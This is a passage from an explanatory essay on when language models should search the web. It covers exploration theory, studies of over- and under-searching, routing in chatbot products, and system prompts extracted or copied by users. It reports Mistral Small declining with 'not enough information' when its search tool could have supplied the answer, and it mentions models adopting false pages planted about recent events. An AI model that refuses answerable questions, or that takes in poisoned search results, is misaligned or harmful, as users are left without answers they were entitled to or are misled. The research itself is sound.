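- **If the sum is finite** and no single attempt is certain to succeed, there is some constant *c* such that no algorithm can get within *c* of the best possible reward in every MDP compatible with what the agent knows. This assumes that the agent has at least two states, is unaware of at least one action, and could do better than its known actions allow. With only one state, the condition uses D(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of missing actions.
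- **If the sum is infinite**, the agent can learn to behave near-optimally. For any margin and any acceptable risk of failure, it can eventually bring its average reward within that margin of the best achievable. Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm, URMAX, that does so without knowing how many actions there are.

An infinite sum may still grow very slowly. If it grows like the logarithm of the number of attempts, learning takes a manageable (polynomial) amount of time. If it grows only like the logarithm of that logarithm, learning can take exponentially long.

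URMAX stops exploring a state once the sum of the discovery probabilities so far reaches ln(4*N*/δ), where *N* is a limit on the number of states and δ is the acceptable risk of failure. With one state and a risk of 5 per cent, the target is ln(80), or about 4.38.

| Chance of success on attempt *t* | Sum over all attempts | Attempts before stopping |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | Infinite | 44 |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | Infinite | 121 |
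| 1/(*t* + 1)² | 0.64 | The sum never reaches the target |

For a language model, a broad search is like the explore action, and finding the accord's name gives the model a new action, searching for the accord directly. If the model keeps submitting almost the same query, its chance of finding anything new soon falls towards zero. The sum of these chances may then be finite, and more searching won't make up for the decline. Trying different words, languages and kinds of source can slow this decline.

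The theorem concerns an agent's average reward over unlimited time, so 121 wasted attempts hardly affect its result, but they matter a great deal to a user waiting for one answer. The model should therefore weigh the expected benefit of the next search against the time and effort it takes. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that some new agreement affects the answer, missing it does 50 units of harm, and each search has a 40 per cent chance of finding it if it exists. The first search then has an expected benefit of 0.5 × 0.4 × 50, or 10 units. Each failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find. After six failures the probability is about 4.5 per cent, so a seventh search has an expected benefit of only 0.9 units, and the model should stop if the time and effort outweigh that.

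Existing search agents are bad at stopping. *SearchAuditor* (2026) traced failed searches to the step where each one went decisively wrong, and found that the agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after that step. The agents never retrieved the decisive evidence in only 22.8 per cent of the failed searches. That share was 29 to 33 per cent for agents that searched little and 16 to 19 per cent for those that searched a lot. The heavy searchers more often failed by mishandling possible answers or ignoring part of the question, which more searching would not have fixed.

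Halpern and colleagues assume throughout that the agent realises it may be missing something. An agent that doesn't realise this has no reason to explore.

### How products decide

CJR blames ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture on inconsistent decisions about when to search, since the model answered correctly two days later and its developers are unlikely to have retrained it in between. Chatbot companies use automated routing, in which software decides from the question and its context whether to use tools such as search, but they don't disclose how it works. Searching every time would be slower and use more computing power.

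The explanation is plausible, but one question asked on two days can't show how often routing fails. The event also had much more coverage by 5 January, and OpenAI could have changed the routing in between. CJR's conclusion about responsibility is stronger. Wired had called the wrong answers "expected behavior" for models with old training data. CJR replies that it is a "product defect" if a company advertises live search and its product doesn't search when asked a plain question about the news. Users can't see the routing signals, so they can't correct for them.

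*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt extracted from an OpenAI model. The prompt's reasons to search include facts that may change, obscure facts, and decisions that involve a lot of time or money. It also tells the model to search whenever it would otherwise refuse to answer because its knowledge might be out of date.

User-made copies of Claude's instructions contain a stricter rule, which requires a search before any factual answer about the present-day world. According to *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, the rule was new in that model's prompt on 17 April 2026. It reads in part: "Claude's confidence on topics is not an excuse to skip search." The same rule appears on one side of *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, probably the Opus side, because *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026), a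 user-made copy of Fable 5's instructions from June, opens without it.

The rule is probably genuine, since copies on different sites agree on its wording, but Anthropic has not published that wording. This doesn't show that the copies are wrong, because Anthropic states that its published prompts for current models are versions used in some chats with web search turned off, and that it does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that Fable 5.1 described its search guidelines as a separate block outside the published prompt. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence, but this one fits Anthropic's statement.

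Anthropic has published narrower rules of the same kind. In its April prompt for Opus 4.7, it tells the model to use a tool that could supply missing information before asking the user for it. The 9 November version of Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) covers children's doses of over-the-counter medicine. If the model can search, it must find the product's label and check it against an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it must not give a dose from memory. This rule is based on the stakes and applies however sure the model is.

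The stricter rule in the user-made copies avoids the problem of unawareness, because the model only has to recognise that a question is about the present. Its examples are office-holders, prices, laws and the newest product in a category, all of which change often enough to justify a search. Taken literally, though, the rule also requires a search for the capital of France. And it might not cover the letter to the finance minister, because a request for a letter is not a factual question.

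### Searching too little and too much

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether commercial models search when they need to. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about common knowledge. Kale used his 783 questions about older facts and 288 about things that had changed since the cutoff, such as the current head of a company. The table shows how often the models searched. It leaves out two models from the first study because the study's software did not reliably detect their searches.

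| Study and model | Post-cutoff questions | Older facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan: GPT-5 mini | 92% | 1% |
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan: Grok 4 Fast | 90% | 1% |
| Pathirage and Srijomkwan: Mistral Small | 20% | 0% |
| Kale: GPT-5 mini | 88% | 78% |
| Kale: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91% | 87% |

GPT-5 mini searched for 1 per cent of the older facts in one study and 78 per cent in Kale's, probably mostly because Kale's facts were more obscure. Without searching, it answered 99 per cent of the first study's common-knowledge questions correctly but only 52 per cent of Kale's. Its searches therefore seem to match the gaps in its knowledge fairly well, at least for facts that can't have changed.

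Mistral Small made a different mistake. It did not search on 152 of the post-cutoff questions, and on 90 of those it chose "not enough information", although its search tool could have supplied it. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Its instructions were to search only for current or obscure facts, which may have discouraged it, but Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and searched far more. The sentence in OpenAI's extracted prompt about searching instead of refusing is aimed at this behaviour.

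The wording of the questions also mattered. More than half of the post-cutoff questions contained a reference to time, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on 98 to 99 per cent of those, but on only 77 to 82 per cent of the rest. Mistral Small searched on 34 per cent of the questions with a reference to time and 2 per cent of those without. Pathirage and Srijomkwan conclude that their test partly measures sensitivity to wording. That sensitivity is worrying for requests like the letter, which neither refer to time nor ask for a fact.

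In Kale's study, the four models failed to search on 6 to 12 per cent of the post-cutoff questions and got all of those wrong, partly because Kale chose only facts that had changed. In ordinary use, a model that skips a search will often still be right.

The models had trouble searching well, as well as deciding to search. With searches included, they answered 61 to 71 per cent of the post-cutoff questions correctly. Kale found that most errors after a search came from badly written queries or from poor and outdated sources. The model had found the right information and failed to use it in only 7 to 16 per cent of these errors.

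Developers who want to train models to search less need to define an unnecessary search. In *HiPRAG* (2025), the training software has the model answer a step again without searching. If the answer is equivalent, the search counts as unnecessary. A step without a search counts as under-searching if it contains an error. This is sensible for facts that don't change, but it would discourage useful searches about Venn. In nine cases out of ten, a search would confirm that the minister is still in office, so the software would count it as unnecessary. Each of those searches was still worth making, because the model could not know beforehand which minister had left. For facts that can change, a better test would weigh the resources a search uses against the chance that it changes the answer.

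### The case for always searching

A model that always searched would not have to recognise which facts might have changed. Searching every time would also be cheap for each user. OpenAI and Anthropic charge developers $10 for a thousand searches, and Kale found an average cost of about one cent a question. Searching helped even with older facts, raising GPT-5's accuracy on them from 76 to 91 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 41 to 75 per cent.

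Kale also tried a simple program that always searched Google and gave the model a summary of the top two results. The same models answered 85 to 91 per cent of the post-cutoff questions correctly with this program, and 61 to 71 per cent when they ran their own searches. The program used a different search engine, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of always searching, but it shows that a fixed procedure can do better than a model's own judgment.

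At one cent per search, a product that answers 100 million questions a day would spend a million dollars a day if it searched for every one, and users would wait longer even for answers the model already knew. On the common-knowledge questions, the models were right at least 98.5 per cent of the time without searching, so searching could have raised their accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

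Searching can also make a right answer wrong. On the older facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 295 of its 438 wrong answers after searching but changed 33 of its 243 right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, searching helps a model with many errors to correct but would hurt one that is nearly always right. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search generally improves accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at declining those that don't. Over-searching got worse when results were irrelevant and as a conversation went on. If a user had invented the Halden accord, a model might find a page about some other cable agreement and describe that instead.

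False pages are a bigger danger for recent events. In Lai and Huang's tests, models adopted most of the false answers planted about such events. Even so, with the figures used earlier, a search about Venn is worthwhile as long as the model is wrong less than 8 per cent of the time after searching. For the capital of France, almost any risk of a false page is too high to justify a search. The most defensible policy is therefore to search by default for facts that often change, including those that appear only in the model's draft, and to answer from memory when a fact is stable and well known.
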